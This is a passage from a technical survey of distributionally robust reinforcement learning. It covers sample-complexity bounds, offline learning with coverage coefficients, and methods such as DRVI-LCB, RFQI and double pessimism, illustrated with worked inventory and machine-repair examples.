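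The term σH_σ² is compatible with the finding that robustness requires no extra samples under TV sets, because the two results assume different radii. Shi and colleagues give every state-action pair the same radius σ, whereas Yang and colleagues allow smaller radii at some pairs, including zero. If all radii equal σ, the adversary can send the process to the worst state from anywhere, and the earlier range calculation applied to h gives H_σ ≤ 1/σ. The extra term σH_σ² is then at most H_σ. If the adversary is powerless in some states, an advantage there can last much longer, so H_σ can exceed 1/σ. For H_0 = H_σ = 100 and σ = 0.1, the extra term is 1,000, ten times the ordinary one. A planner who trusts part of the model and shrinks the uncertainty set there may therefore need more data.

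In practice H_0 and H_σ are unknown, so a second algorithm computes nominal and robust policies for γ = 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, calculates a lower confidence bound on the robust average of each, and returns the policy with the highest bound. It attains the same rate. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, it switched from nominal to robust policies as σH_0/ε rose from 0.2 to 2, and the number of samples it needed stayed within a constant factor of the number needed by the algorithm that is given both ranges.

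### Continuous states

Every bound so far grows with S, so none applies when the state is continuous, such as position or temperature. The learner then cannot sample every state and must represent the value function by a formula with a limited number of parameters.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, explain why the usual methods fail here. One approach fits the parameters by minimizing the error in the Bellman equation, but the adversary's minimization makes this objective nonconvex. Another alternates between a Bellman backup and a projection onto the functions that the formula can represent. This may diverge because the backup is a contraction in the largest error over all states, while the projection minimizes an average squared error. An earlier guarantee against divergence requires that no kernel in the set gives any event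 more than 1/γ times its nominal probability. At γ = 0.99 this allows an increase of only about 1%, which leaves hardly any robustness.

They replace the ball with a mixture set. The modeller specifies K kernels, for example a stock-control model with low, normal and peak demand. In each state the adversary chooses only K weights, even though each kernel is infinite-dimensional, and the next state follows the weighted mixture of the kernels. This suits physical systems and simulators whose behaviour depends on a few parameters, such as the friction in a robot's joints.

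For these sets, the method of Li and colleagues uses about 1/ε² samples to find a policy that is ε-optimal, apart from the error introduced by the chosen formula for the value function. It evaluates a policy by gradually improving the adversary's weights from samples, then improves the policy and repeats. Its memory use does not depend on the number of states, and it works without limits on the discount factor or the size of the set. The rate in ε is the best possible because the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP when all K kernels are the same, and ordinary MDPs already require about 1/ε² samples.

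The learner in this setting has the advantage of sampling from each of the K kernels, so it observes the adverse environments directly. In the earlier results, it observes only the nominal environment and has to calculate what the adversary would do.

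## 2021 to 2023: learning from fixed data, and what the data must cover

A learner with a simulator decides how often to sample each state and action, whereas in a fixed dataset those frequencies are already set. Suppose the previous shopkeeper's ledger records 1,000 orders of one unit and only two orders of two units, all placed with an empty shelf in the last period. Every order of one sold out, so the new shopkeeper cannot tell from these how often a second customer came. Both orders of two also sold out, which would happen with probability 1/4 if two customers came half the time.

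With a KL radius of 0.082, the plug-in method estimates a robust profit of 12 from ordering two units. The estimated probability of selling both is 1, and a KL ball around a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome contains only that distribution. The true robust profit is 5, less than the 6 from ordering one, so the method chooses the wrong quantity. The uncertainty set covers changes in the environment, but here it does not protect against a lack of data.

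Robust offline learning faces two distribution shifts. The *behaviour policy* π^b, which produced the data, differs from the policy the learner is looking for, and the kernel after deployment differs from the nominal one. The shifts can compound. A state may be rare in the data because π^b avoided it and the nominal kernel seldom led there, yet matter a great deal to a good policy under a worse kernel.

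### When the data cover everything

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the first shift by assuming that the data include every state-action pair with at least some minimum frequency. They showed how to estimate the robust value of any given policy under a KL set, then built a learning algorithm on this estimate. With n data points, the learned policy falls short of the best robust value by an amount of order 1/√n.

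They call the algorithm minimax-optimal, but that describes only the dependence on n. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* points out, their bound left the dependence on the effective horizon unspecified. In terms of sample complexity, it is

S²A e^(O(1/(1 − γ))) / ((1 − γ)⁴σ²ε²),

where O(·) hides a constant in the exponent. At γ = 0.99, a constant of 1 would already contribute the factor of 10⁴³ that also appeared in the first simulator bound for KL sets.

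*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an offline bound without the exponential, S/(ν_min p_min²(1 − γ)⁴ε²), where ν_min is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data. If the data are spread evenly over all SA pairs, ν_min is 1/(SA) and the bound equals the simulator bound from the same work. With 100 states and 10 actions, ν_min is then 0.001. If one pair instead has a frequency of one in a million, the bound is 1,000 times as large, even if no sensible policy would use that pair.

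### Covering only what the robust policy needs

Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, first circulated in 2022, require coverage only of the pairs that the best robust policy π⋆ visits. They measure it by the *robust single-policy clipped concentrability coefficient*:

C⋆_rob = max over s, a, h and P ∈ U^σ(P0) of min{ d_h^{⋆,P}(s, a), 1/S } / d_h^b(s, a).

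- The denominator d_h^b(s, a) is the probability that an episode in the dataset has state s and action a in period h. It depends on the behaviour policy and the nominal kernel.
- In the numerator, d_h^{⋆,P}(s, a) is the probability that π⋆ is in state s and takes action a in period h when the kernel is P.
- The maximum over P means that the data must cover the pairs that π⋆ visits under every kernel in the uncertainty set.
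- The limit of 1/S, the "clipping", reduces the data required for states in which π⋆ spends much of its time.

A ratio of 0/0 counts as zero, so pairs that π⋆ never visits don't matter. For discounted problems, a discounted share of time replaces the probability in period h. The coefficient is at least 1/S, and at most A if the data are spread evenly over all pairs. Similar visitation ratios also appear in online learning.

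Consider a machine that is either working or broken. It starts out working and runs for two periods. It breaks after the first period with nominal probability 0.05, which an adversary with a KL radius of 0.14 can raise to 0.20. The best robust policy runs a working machine and repairs a broken one. The previous operator also always ran a working machine, but repaired a broken one only with probability q.

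In the second period, the best robust policy runs a working machine with probability at least 0.8, and clipping reduces this to 0.5. The data contain this pair with probability 0.95, so the ratio is about 0.53. The policy repairs a broken machine with probability up to 0.20, and the data contain a repair with probability 0.05q, so the ratio for repairs is 4/q, which determines the coefficient.

| Previous operator repaired a broken machine | Coefficient for the nominal kernel alone | C⋆_rob |
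|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 4 |
| One time in 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Never | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first row, the data come from π⋆, the policy that the learner is looking for. The coefficient is still 4, because breakdowns can become four times as frequent after deployment. With KL sets, data from π⋆ always give a finite coefficient, since the adversary cannot create new transitions. With an unrestricted TV set, the coefficient could be infinite even for data from π⋆.

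### Why the usual penalty is too small

Ordinary offline learning handles sparse data by following the *principle of pessimism*, subtracting from each estimated value a penalty at least as large as its likely error. An action that looks good only because of a few lucky records then loses its apparent advantage. In 2021 and 2022, several groups proved that, with these penalties, ordinary offline learning works even if the data cover only one good policy.

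Those penalties bound the error in an expected next value, which is linear in the transition probabilities. The robust value is nonlinear in them and, as Shi and Chi note, has no closed form in general. With a KL set, a small error in the probability of a rare event can become a large error in its worst-case probability.

The next table shows this for a machine that breaks with nominal probability q, using a KL radius of 0.1. The last two columns give the standard errors of the estimated probability and the resulting worst-case probability when the number of observations, N, is large.

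| Nominal q | Worst-case probability | Standard error, nominal | Standard error, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.30/√N | 0.46/√N |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.032/√N | 0.32/√N |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 0.001/√N | 1.3/√N |

As the breakdown becomes rarer, the ordinary error keeps shrinking, while the robust error falls at first and then grows. In the last row, a penalty based on the ordinary error would be about 1,300 times too small. For very rare breakdowns, the robust error grows roughly like 1/√(qN), apart from logarithmic factors, so a penalty for KL sets has to depend on the smallest transition probability.

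### DRVI-LCB

Shi and Chi's algorithm, distributionally robust value iteration with lower confidence bounds (DRVI-LCB), works as follows for a problem with H periods.

1. Thin the dataset so that the remaining transitions behave like independent draws, and count the observations N_h(s, a) of each pair in each period.
2. Estimate the nominal kernel by the observed frequencies P̂_h(s' | s, a).
3. Start with V̂_{H+1} = 0 and work backwards. For each pair, use the KL dual formula to compute the worst expected next value w_h(s, a) in the ball of radius σ around P̂_h.
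4. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = max{ 0, r_h(s, a) + w_h(s, a) − b_h(s, a) }, where b_h is the penalty.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂_h(s, a) and let V̂_h(s) be that value.

Without logarithmic factors, and with c for a constant, the penalty is

b_h(s, a) = min{ H, c(H/σ) / √( P̂_min(s, a) N_h(s, a) ) },

where P̂_min(s, a) is the smallest positive frequency among the next states observed after the pair. The penalty is H if the pair never occurs. All of its inputs come from the data or from the modeller. For the two lucky orders in the ledger, the formula reaches the upper limit H, so the learner assigns them no value and orders one unit.

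The penalty can be far larger than the statistical error. The earlier action has next values 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a KL radius of 0.1. After N observations, the standard error of its worst-case mean is about 4.3/√N, while the penalty, with c = 1 and H replaced by 10, is about 316/√N. Most of the difference comes from the factor 1/σ, which keeps growing as the radius shrinks, even though the problem approaches an ordinary MDP.

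### Why the coefficient controls the loss

With high probability, the penalty is large enough to make V̂ at most the true robust value of the returned policy π̂. The loss from using π̂ is then at most V^{⋆,σ} − V̂. To bound this difference, follow π⋆ under the kernel P in the true uncertainty set that is worst for V̂. Each period adds at most twice the penalty:

V_1^{⋆,σ} − V̂_1 ≤ 2 Σ_h Σ_s d_h^{⋆,P}(s) b_h(s, π⋆(s)).

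Penalties at pairs that π⋆ does not visit therefore cannot hurt. The kernel P depends on the data through V̂, so the coefficient must allow for every kernel in the set.

A dataset of K episodes contains about K d_h^b(s, a) observations of a pair in period h. Fix h, and write d(s) for the probability that π⋆ visits s and d^b(s) for the probability of the matching pair in the data. The definition of C⋆_rob gives 1/d^b(s) ≤ C⋆_rob (1/d(s) + S), so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

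Σ_s d(s)/√d^b(s) ≤ √( Σ_s d(s)/d^b(s) ) ≤ √( C⋆_rob Σ_s (1 + S d(s)) ) = √(2S C⋆_rob).

Clipping thus adds only a factor of √2 here, although it can make the coefficient much smaller. Summing over H periods gives a loss of about (H²/σ)√(S C⋆_rob/(P⋆_min K)), where P⋆_min is the smallest positive nominal probability of any transition that can follow an action of π⋆. The loss is below ε once K reaches S C⋆_rob H⁴/(P⋆_min σ²ε²). Each episode has H transitions, so the number of transitions needed grows as H⁵, as listed in the next table.

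### How close the bounds are

The table compares Shi and Chi's upper bounds for DRVI-LCB with their lower bounds for any algorithm. All bounds are in single transitions, and C stands for C⋆_rob.

| Horizon | Sufficient, any σ | Necessary, small σ | Necessary, σ of order log(1/P⋆_min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | SC / (P⋆_min(1 − γ)⁴σ²ε²) | SC / ((1 − γ)³ε²), for σ up to order 1 − γ | SC / (P⋆_min(1 − γ)²σ²ε²) |
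| H periods | SCH⁵ / (P⋆_min σ²ε²) | SCH⁴ / ε², for σ up to order 1/H | SCH³ / (P⋆_min σ²ε²) |

For radii of order log(1/P⋆_min), the bounds depend on S, C, P⋆_min, σ and ε in the same way but differ by a factor of the horizon squared, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound in the last column cannot hold for arbitrarily large radii, because once every KL ball is large enough to include a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst reachable next state, the required number of samples stops depending on ε, as Wang and colleagues later showed for learning with a simulator.

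For small radii, the lower bound equals the sample complexity of ordinary offline learning, while the upper bound grows without limit as σ goes to zero. At γ = 0.99, σ = 0.01 and P⋆_min = 0.001, the upper bound is 10⁹ times the lower bound. The simulator bounds of Wang and colleagues approach the sample complexity of ordinary learning as σ shrinks, which suggests that much of this gap exists because the upper bound is loose. Shi and Chi prove no lower bound for the radii between the two ranges.

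The upper bound also requires a minimum amount of data, which doesn't depend on ε but grows as the rarest state-action pair in the dataset and the rarest transition become rarer. For evenly spread data, C⋆_rob is at most A and the discounted bound becomes SA/(P⋆_min(1 − γ)⁴σ²ε²). This is linear in S, whereas the earlier full-coverage bounds were quadratic.

Shi and Chi tested DRVI-LCB on the gambler's problem, in which a player bets part of a balance on each coin flip and tries to reach a target before going broke. DRVI-LCB came closer to the best robust value than the same value iteration without a penalty, especially with small datasets. This supports the use of pessimism, but each bet has only two outcomes, so the game is an easy test of a penalty designed for rare transitions.

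### Robustness instead of a penalty

Two papers from 2023 use a robust MDP to solve the ordinary offline problem. The aim is a high value under the nominal kernel, and the uncertainty set represents only what the data leave uncertain. Earlier work by Iyengar and by Wiesemann and colleagues had already sized uncertainty sets by estimation error. The 2023 papers show how much data this approach needs when the dataset covers only one good policy. In these results, C is the coefficient for the nominal kernel alone.

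Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start with a TV ball around each estimated row. Its radius is

min{ 1, √( S log(SA/δ) / (8N(s, a)) ) },

where N(s, a) is the number of observations of the pair and δ is the permitted probability of error. A pair that never occurs gets no reward and leads back to the same state for ever, so its value is zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ball around every row contains the true one. The robust value of any policy is then at most its true value, so the robust planner is pessimistic without a separate penalty. Robust value iteration returns an ε-optimal policy from about S²C/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples.

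This exceeds the best possible bound by a factor of S/(1 − γ), because building a set that contains an entire distribution is harder than estimating one mean. Suppose there are 100 states and 10 actions, with 10,000 observations of one state-action pair. At δ = 0.05, the TV radius for that pair is 0.11, so the adversary can lower the expected next value by up to 11% of the range of values, whereas the standard error of that expected value is at most 0.5% of the range.

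Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023) independently proposed almost the same method in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* and proved bounds of the same order for four kinds of set. The sets have radii of order √(S/N(s, a)) for TV and Wasserstein and S/N(s, a) for KL and χ². For KL and χ², they add a small constant to the count of every next state before estimating the row. Otherwise a possible next state missing from the data would have estimated probability zero, and no ball of finite radius could contain the true row.

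They also found an error in an earlier version of Wang and Zou's work. Wang and Zou had applied a concentration inequality for single numbers to a whole distribution, and so obtained S instead of S². The published version gives S².

### A smaller set that may miss the true kernel

Wang and Zou remove the excess factor by giving up the requirement that the set contain the true kernel. They use a χ² ball of radius c/N(s, a), where c contains only constants and logarithms. As long as the cap in the χ² dual formula stays at the highest next value, the worst-case mean is

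(estimated mean) − √( c × variance / N(s, a) ),

which is the estimated mean minus √c standard errors. The robust backup thus contains the kind of penalty that ordinary offline learning subtracts explicitly. The true row is typically at a χ² distance of about S/N(s, a) from the estimate, so for large S it lies outside the ball. That does no harm, because the planner needs a cautious estimate of one expected value and not of all S probabilities.

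The bound improves to SC/((1 − γ)³ε²), which matches the lower bound for ordinary offline learning and Gen Li and co-authors' result, the best earlier one with explicit penalties. It holds only for datasets larger than about 1/((1 − γ)SCμ_min²), where μ_min is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data. With γ = 0.99, S = 100, C = 1 and μ_min = 10⁻⁵, this minimum is about 10¹⁰. The main term is 10⁸/ε², which is smaller than the minimum until ε falls to 0.1, where values can be as large as 100. A few records of a useless action can raise the minimum considerably by lowering μ_min.

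The proof also uses a large constant, c = 48 log(4SAN/((1 − γ)δ)), where N is the size of the whole dataset. In the example above, with a million transitions, the adversary can subtract about 38 standard errors, or up to 19% of the range, which is more than the TV ball allows. Wang and Zou describe the χ² set as a subset of the TV set, but with these constants that is guaranteed only when there are roughly 300 states or more.

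| Method | Radius or penalty for N(s, a) observations | Set contains the true kernel | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Li and co-authors | Variance-based penalty | No set | SC / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Wang and Zou, TV | √(S/N(s, a)) | With high probability | S²C / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Panaganti and colleagues | √(S/N(s, a)) for TV and Wasserstein, S/N(s, a) for KL and χ² | With high probability | S²C / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
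| Wang and Zou, χ² | 1/N(s, a) | Not necessarily | SC / ((1 − γ)³ε²), above a minimum |

Panaganti and colleagues use the coefficient without clipping, which is at least as large as the clipped one in the other rows.

All of these sets are (s,a)-rectangular, so robust value iteration solves the planning problem in polynomial time. Uehara and Sun (2021) had earlier proposed optimising over every kernel whose data-weighted average squared deviation from the estimate stays below a limit. That single limit links the states, and planning with such sets can be NP-hard.

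In experiments, robust sets and penalties performed about equally well. Panaganti and colleagues used FrozenLake, a game with 16 states in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. In one dataset, the behaviour policy followed the optimal policy half the time and acted at random otherwise. Their TV method learned the optimal policy from about 4,000 samples, while ordinary value iteration on the estimated kernel had not found it after 100,000. The robust method did slightly worse than the best penalty method, but it used the radius from the theory unchanged, whereas the penalty methods needed tuning.

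Caution was a disadvantage when the data covered every state-action pair equally. Ordinary value iteration found the optimum with fewer samples than the robust method, which in turn beat both penalty methods. In Wang and Zou's experiments on FrozenLake and on random MDPs with 30 states and 20 actions, their robust method and the penalty method improved at about the same rate, while ordinary planning was much slower and sometimes settled on a worse policy.

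*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a different argument for robust sets. It considers estimators that return a policy and a lower bound on its expected reward. For the robust estimator with radius ρ and T observations, the probability that this bound exceeds the policy's true expected reward falls roughly like e^(−ρT). No other estimator with the same error rate gives a less conservative bound. Ignoring lower-order terms, a 1% chance of this error after 1,000 observations corresponds to a radius of log(100)/1,000, or about 0.005.

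### Caution about data is not protection against change

Robust value iteration around an estimated kernel converges to the best policy for the nominal kernel if the radius shrinks as data accumulate, and to the best robust policy if the radius stays at σ.

With enough sales records, a shopkeeper whose uncertainty set covers only estimation error would order two units in the last period, which is the worse choice if a rival opens. A shopkeeper whose uncertainty set has a fixed TV radius of 0.2 would still order one unit. The guarantees of Wang and Zou and of Panaganti and colleagues concern only the shop without the rival.

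DRVI-LCB accounts for both risks by combining a fixed radius with a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate. Later work extends this combination, under the name "double pessimism", to models with too many states to list.

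## 2022 to 2026: fixed data in large state spaces

DRVI-LCB and the other methods for small problems count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. For a walking robot, whose state consists of joint angles and speeds, almost all of these counts are zero or one. The learner has to generalize from recorded states to similar ones, so it uses *function approximation*, which represents the value function or the kernel with a formula or neural network that has adjustable parameters. Sample bounds then depend mainly on the size of the class of candidate functions, usually through its logarithm, instead of on S and A.

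### Why the ordinary method fails

The standard offline method is fitted Q-iteration (FQI). Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Given a guess Q_k, the learner computes a target r + γ max_{a'} Q_k(s', a') for every recorded transition and fits Q_{k+1} to these targets by least squares. Each record needs only one next state, because the targets average to the Bellman backup.

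The robust backup is nonlinear in the kernel, so this averaging fails. If the learner applied the TV dual formula to each recorded next state separately, the best cap for a single value v would be v itself, and the targets would average to (1 − σ)E[v] + σ min v. In the earlier worked example, with values 10, 6 and 0 and σ = 0.2, this gives 6.56 instead of the correct 6.2. More data would not remove the error, because the adversary takes probability from the best outcomes, and a single next state doesn't show which outcomes those are. The correct calculation needs the best cap η for each state-action pair, and there may be infinitely many pairs.

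FQI also relies on *closure*, meaning that the backup of any function in the class must lie in the class, at least approximately. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability x and otherwise to a state worth 6, and the worst state anywhere is worth 0. The ordinary mean, 6 + 4x, is linear in x. With a TV radius of 0.2, the worst-case mean is 4 + 4x for x above 0.2. For x below 0.2, the adversary takes all the probability from the state worth 10 and the rest from the state worth 6, so the mean stays at 4.8. The robust backup is therefore not a linear function of x, although the ordinary backup is. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* identifies this lack of closure in common function classes as a key difficulty, because it makes approximation errors hard to control.

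### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapted fitted Q-iteration (FQI) to total variation (TV) uncertainty sets. Its algorithm, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), learns the caps for all state-action pairs in one regression.

The TV dual formula contains min v, the lowest value of any state. A learner with a table can look this up, but searching a huge state space for it is infeasible. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume a *fail state*, such as a robot having fallen and being unable to get up, which gives no reward and which the process never leaves under any action or kernel. Since rewards are not negative, the fail state's value of 0 is the minimum. The learner knows this value without any data from the fail state, which also matters in online learning.

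With min v = 0, and writing (x)_+ for the larger of x and 0, the worst-case mean becomes

max over η of { (1 − σ)η − E[(η − v)_+] }.

Now replace the number η by a function g(s, a), and choose g to minimize the average over the data of

(g(s, a) − v(s'))_+ − (1 − σ) g(s, a).

If g can be any function, it can take a different value at each pair, so minimizing the average solves the problem for every pair at once. This is quantile regression, and the best g(s, a) is the level that the next value is at or below with probability 1 − σ. In the example worked out by hand, the next value is 10 with probability 0.7, so the 80% level is 10, the same cap as before.

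The full algorithm is as follows.

1. Set Q_0 = 0.
2. For the current Q_k, let v(s') = max_{a'} Q_k(s', a') and fit g_k by the quantile regression.
3. For each recorded transition, compute the target r + γ(1 − σ) g_k(s, a) − γ (g_k(s, a) − v(s'))_+.
4. Fit Q_{k+1} to these targets by least squares, and return to step 2.
5. After K rounds, choose the action with the highest Q_K(s, a) in each state.

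Once g_k is fixed, the expected target is linear in the nominal kernel, so a single sampled next state again gives an unbiased target. The correct backup is a maximum over caps, so an inaccurate g_k can only make the expected target too low, which is the cautious direction.

### What RFQI assumes and guarantees

RFQI has no penalty for sparse data, so its guarantee requires *full concentrability*, meaning that for every policy and every state-action pair, the policy's visit frequency is at most √C times the data frequency. This is a strong condition, but it concerns only visits under the nominal kernel P0. That is enough because the worst kernel moves probability only into the fail state, whose value the learner already knows. No other state becomes more likely than under P0, so errors at those states cannot gain weight. By contrast, the KL adversary in the machine example could make breakdowns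 four times as frequent.

Let F be the class of candidate Q-functions and G the class of candidate caps. Let ε_c be the largest mean squared distance between a robust backup of a function in F and the closest member of F, and let ε_dual be the corresponding shortfall for G. With N transitions and probability at least 1 − 2δ, the loss in robust value, averaged over starting states, is at most

γ^K/(1 − γ)² + √C(√(6ε_c) + γε_dual)/(1 − γ)² + (16/(σ(1 − γ)³)) √(18C log(2|F||G|/δ)/N).

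The three terms come from stopping after K rounds, the limits of the function classes, and the finite sample. To prove the bound, Panaganti and colleagues first show that the policy's loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average error of Q_K. Each round multiplies the old error by at most γ and adds new errors from the two regressions, so the accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest new error. The sampling part of each new error is of order 1/√N, by standard results for regression over a finite class.

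Ignoring the first two terms, the learner needs about C log(|F||G|)/(σ²(1 − γ)⁶ε²) samples. Panaganti and colleagues report a fourth power of the effective horizon because they allow an error of ε/(1 − γ) instead of ε. The factor 1/σ² seems to come from allowing caps as large as 2/(σ(1 − γ)). The best cap never exceeds the highest value, 1/(1 − γ), so a tighter analysis could probably remove this factor.

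The second term is a more serious limitation because more data cannot reduce it. At γ = 0.99 and C = 1, a root-mean-square closure error of 0.01 adds 245 to the bound, even though values never exceed 100. The theorem is therefore informative only if F is almost exactly closed under the robust backup.

### Tests on simulated robots

Panaganti and colleagues tested a neural-network version of RFQI on Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah. They trained RFQI and FQI on the same data, 100,000 transitions for Cartpole and a million for each robot dataset, and then tested both with the simulator's physics changed. Both programs chose only among actions similar to the recorded ones. This restriction guards against sparse data, but the theory does not include it.

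| Task and change | Reward with FQI | Reward with RFQI |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, front joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

On Cartpole, when each action had a 40% chance of being perturbed, RFQI's reward was 75% higher than FQI's. RFQI performed about as well as a "soft-robust" method that trained online in several versions of the simulator, though RFQI used data from only one.

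RFQI did not always help. The two methods performed similarly when the Hopper's actuator range or thigh stiffness changed, and when the Half-Cheetah's joint damping or friction changed. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the data contained too little information about these parameters. They chose σ from a grid between 0.2 and 0.6, using 0.5 for Cartpole and the Hopper and 0.3 for the Half-Cheetah. A user who cannot test in the changed environment would have to choose σ by judgement.

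### Double pessimism

*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the full coverage requirement with one that the data cover the best robust policy π⋆. Its method, Doubly Pessimistic Model-based Policy Optimization (P2MPO), learns a model of the kernel instead of a Q-function. It needs a model class that contains the nominal kernel, but it doesn't need closure under the robust backup. Given n recorded episodes, it works as follows for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

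1. For each period h, find the model P̂_h in the class that makes the recorded transitions most likely.
2. Form a confidence set of all models P_h in the class for which the average of ( Σ_{s'} |P_h(s' | s, a) − P̂_h(s' | s, a)| )² over the recorded pairs is at most ξ.
3. Score each policy π by J(π) = min_P min_{P' ∈ U^σ(P)} V^{π,P'}(s_1), where P ranges over the confidence set.
4. Return the policy with the highest score.

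P2MPO takes a minimum over P to guard against estimation error and a minimum over P' to guard against a change of environment. The confidence set for P shrinks as data accumulate, while the radius of the set for P' stays at σ. DRVI-LCB also guards against both, but unlike P2MPO, it needs a count for each state-action pair and the formula for KL sets to compute its penalty.

The plug-in method estimated the value of ordering two units from the only two such orders in the shopkeeper's ledger, both of them lucky. Two records are too few to rule out a 0.5 probability of two customers, so P2MPO's confidence set also contains models with that probability. The KL ball of radius 0.082 around 0.5 extends down to 0.3, so P2MPO values an order of two at 5 or less. The 1,000 records of single orders keep the value of ordering one close to 6, so the shopkeeper orders one.

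### Coverage for general models

Blanchet and colleagues measure coverage by the *robust partial coverage coefficient*

C_rp = max over h and P ∈ U^σ(P0) of Σ_{s,a} d_h^{⋆,P}(s, a)² / d_h^b(s, a),

where d_h^{⋆,P} and d_h^b are, as before, the visit probabilities of π⋆ under kernel P and of the data. For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. Shi and Chi's coefficient depends on the worst single pair, while C_rp averages the ratio d_h^{⋆,P}/d_h^b over the pairs that π⋆ visits. In the second period of the machine example, C_rp is about 1.5 if the previous operator always repaired a broken machine and about 17 if the operator repaired one time in 20. Shi and Chi's coefficients were 4 and 80. If the operator never made a repair, both are infinite.

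The loss is at most √C_rp Σ_h √Err_h, where Err_h is the largest mean squared error, over the data, that any model in the confidence set makes when predicting a worst-case next value.

First, if the confidence set contains P0, J(π) never exceeds the true robust value of π. The returned policy π̂ has the highest score, so J(π̂) ≥ J(π⋆), and the true robust value of π̂ is therefore at least J(π⋆). Its loss is at most the true robust value of π⋆ minus J(π⋆).

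Next, let P be the model in the confidence set that gives J(π⋆). In each period, the difference between the robust values of π⋆ around P0 and around P is at most the error in predicting the worst-case next value plus the expected difference in the following period. That expectation uses the kernel in U^σ(P0) that is worst for the value function computed from P. Applying this bound repeatedly bounds the difference by a sum of prediction errors along the path of π⋆ under this kernel.

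Finally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the average error along that path by √C_rp times the root-mean-square error over the data. The kernel lies in the uncertainty set around P0, so C_rp only has to cover the kernels in that set.

### From tables to neural networks

For TV sets, P2MPO needs about C_rp H⁴ log M/ε² episodes, where M is the bracketing number of the model class, the number of models needed to approximate it closely. In a factored model, the state has m components, each with k possible values, and each component's next value depends only on the action and p of the components.

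| Model class | What replaces log M, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Tabular | S²A |
| Factored | m²k^(1+p)A |
| Kernel | a power of log n |
| Neural, very wide networks | a power of log n |

A system of 20 machines, each working or broken, has about a million states, so S² is about 10¹². If each machine's next condition depends on its current condition and those of two others, the factored term is only 6,400A. Coverage may still be a problem, because C_rp can grow exponentially with the number of components. If 20 independent components each multiplied C_rp by 1.5, it would be about 3,300.

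In the kernel model, the transition density belongs to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions that may be infinite-dimensional. The kernel here is a measure of similarity between points, not a transition kernel. If its eigenvalues fall as fast as exp(−j^β) for some β below 1/2, log M grows like (log n)^(1+1/β). The neural result covers two-layer networks whose weights stay close enough to their starting values that the networks behave like a kernel model. The number of hidden units must be at least proportional to n⁴, or at least 10¹² for 1,000 episodes, so the result hardly applies to networks used in practice.

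With KL sets, the bound on the number of episodes gains a factor of e^(2H/λ)/σ², where λ is an assumed lower limit on the optimal dual variable in the KL dual formula. At H = 100 and λ = 10, the exponential alone is about 5 × 10⁸. For small state spaces, Blanchet and colleagues could remove the exponential with Shi and Chi's techniques, but the bound would then depend on the probabilities of the rarest transition and the rarest recorded state-action pair. In a continuous state space, these probabilities can be arbitrarily small. Whether a bound can avoid both the exponential and the dependence on these probabilities is an open question.

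Blanchet and colleagues also extend double pessimism to games with several players. They could not extend it to s-rectangular sets under partial coverage.

### What P2MPO cannot compute

P2MPO specifies an optimization problem without an efficient way to solve it. The limit ξ applies to an average over all recorded pairs, so a model can fit badly in one state only if it fits well in others. This is the same kind of link between states that can make planning NP-hard. Even if the pairs were independent, a backup would require a separate minimization at each of a huge number of pairs. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the method relies on strong oracles, which are subroutines assumed to solve these problems, and that it cannot be implemented in practice.

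RFQI reduces the problem to ordinary regressions, which neural networks can solve approximately, but its guarantee requires data that cover the states and actions any policy might visit.

### Linear models that stay closed

One way to get both computation and a guarantee under partial coverage is to choose an uncertainty set that suits the function class. In a *d-rectangular linear* robust MDP, the learner knows d features φ_i(s, a), which are nonnegative and sum to 1. The nominal kernel and the reward are

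P0_h(· | s, a) = Σ_{i=1}^{d} φ_i(s, a) μ_{h,i}(·),  r_h(s, a) = Σ_{i=1}^{d} φ_i(s, a) θ_{h,i},

where the distributions μ_{h,i}, called factors, are unknown. The adversary may replace each factor with any distribution within distance σ of it, independently of the other factors. This is the factor model from the planning literature with a ball around each factor. Researchers also use it for online learning, for example in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

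Let ν_{h,i} be the lowest expected next value that the adversary can reach by changing factor i. As in the planning model, the same changed factors are worst for every state and action, so the robust backup is

Σ_i φ_i(s, a) (θ_{h,i} + ν_{h,i}).

The backup of any value function is therefore linear in the features, which solves the closure problem. Computing the backup takes only d one-dimensional searches per period, instead of one for each state-action pair.

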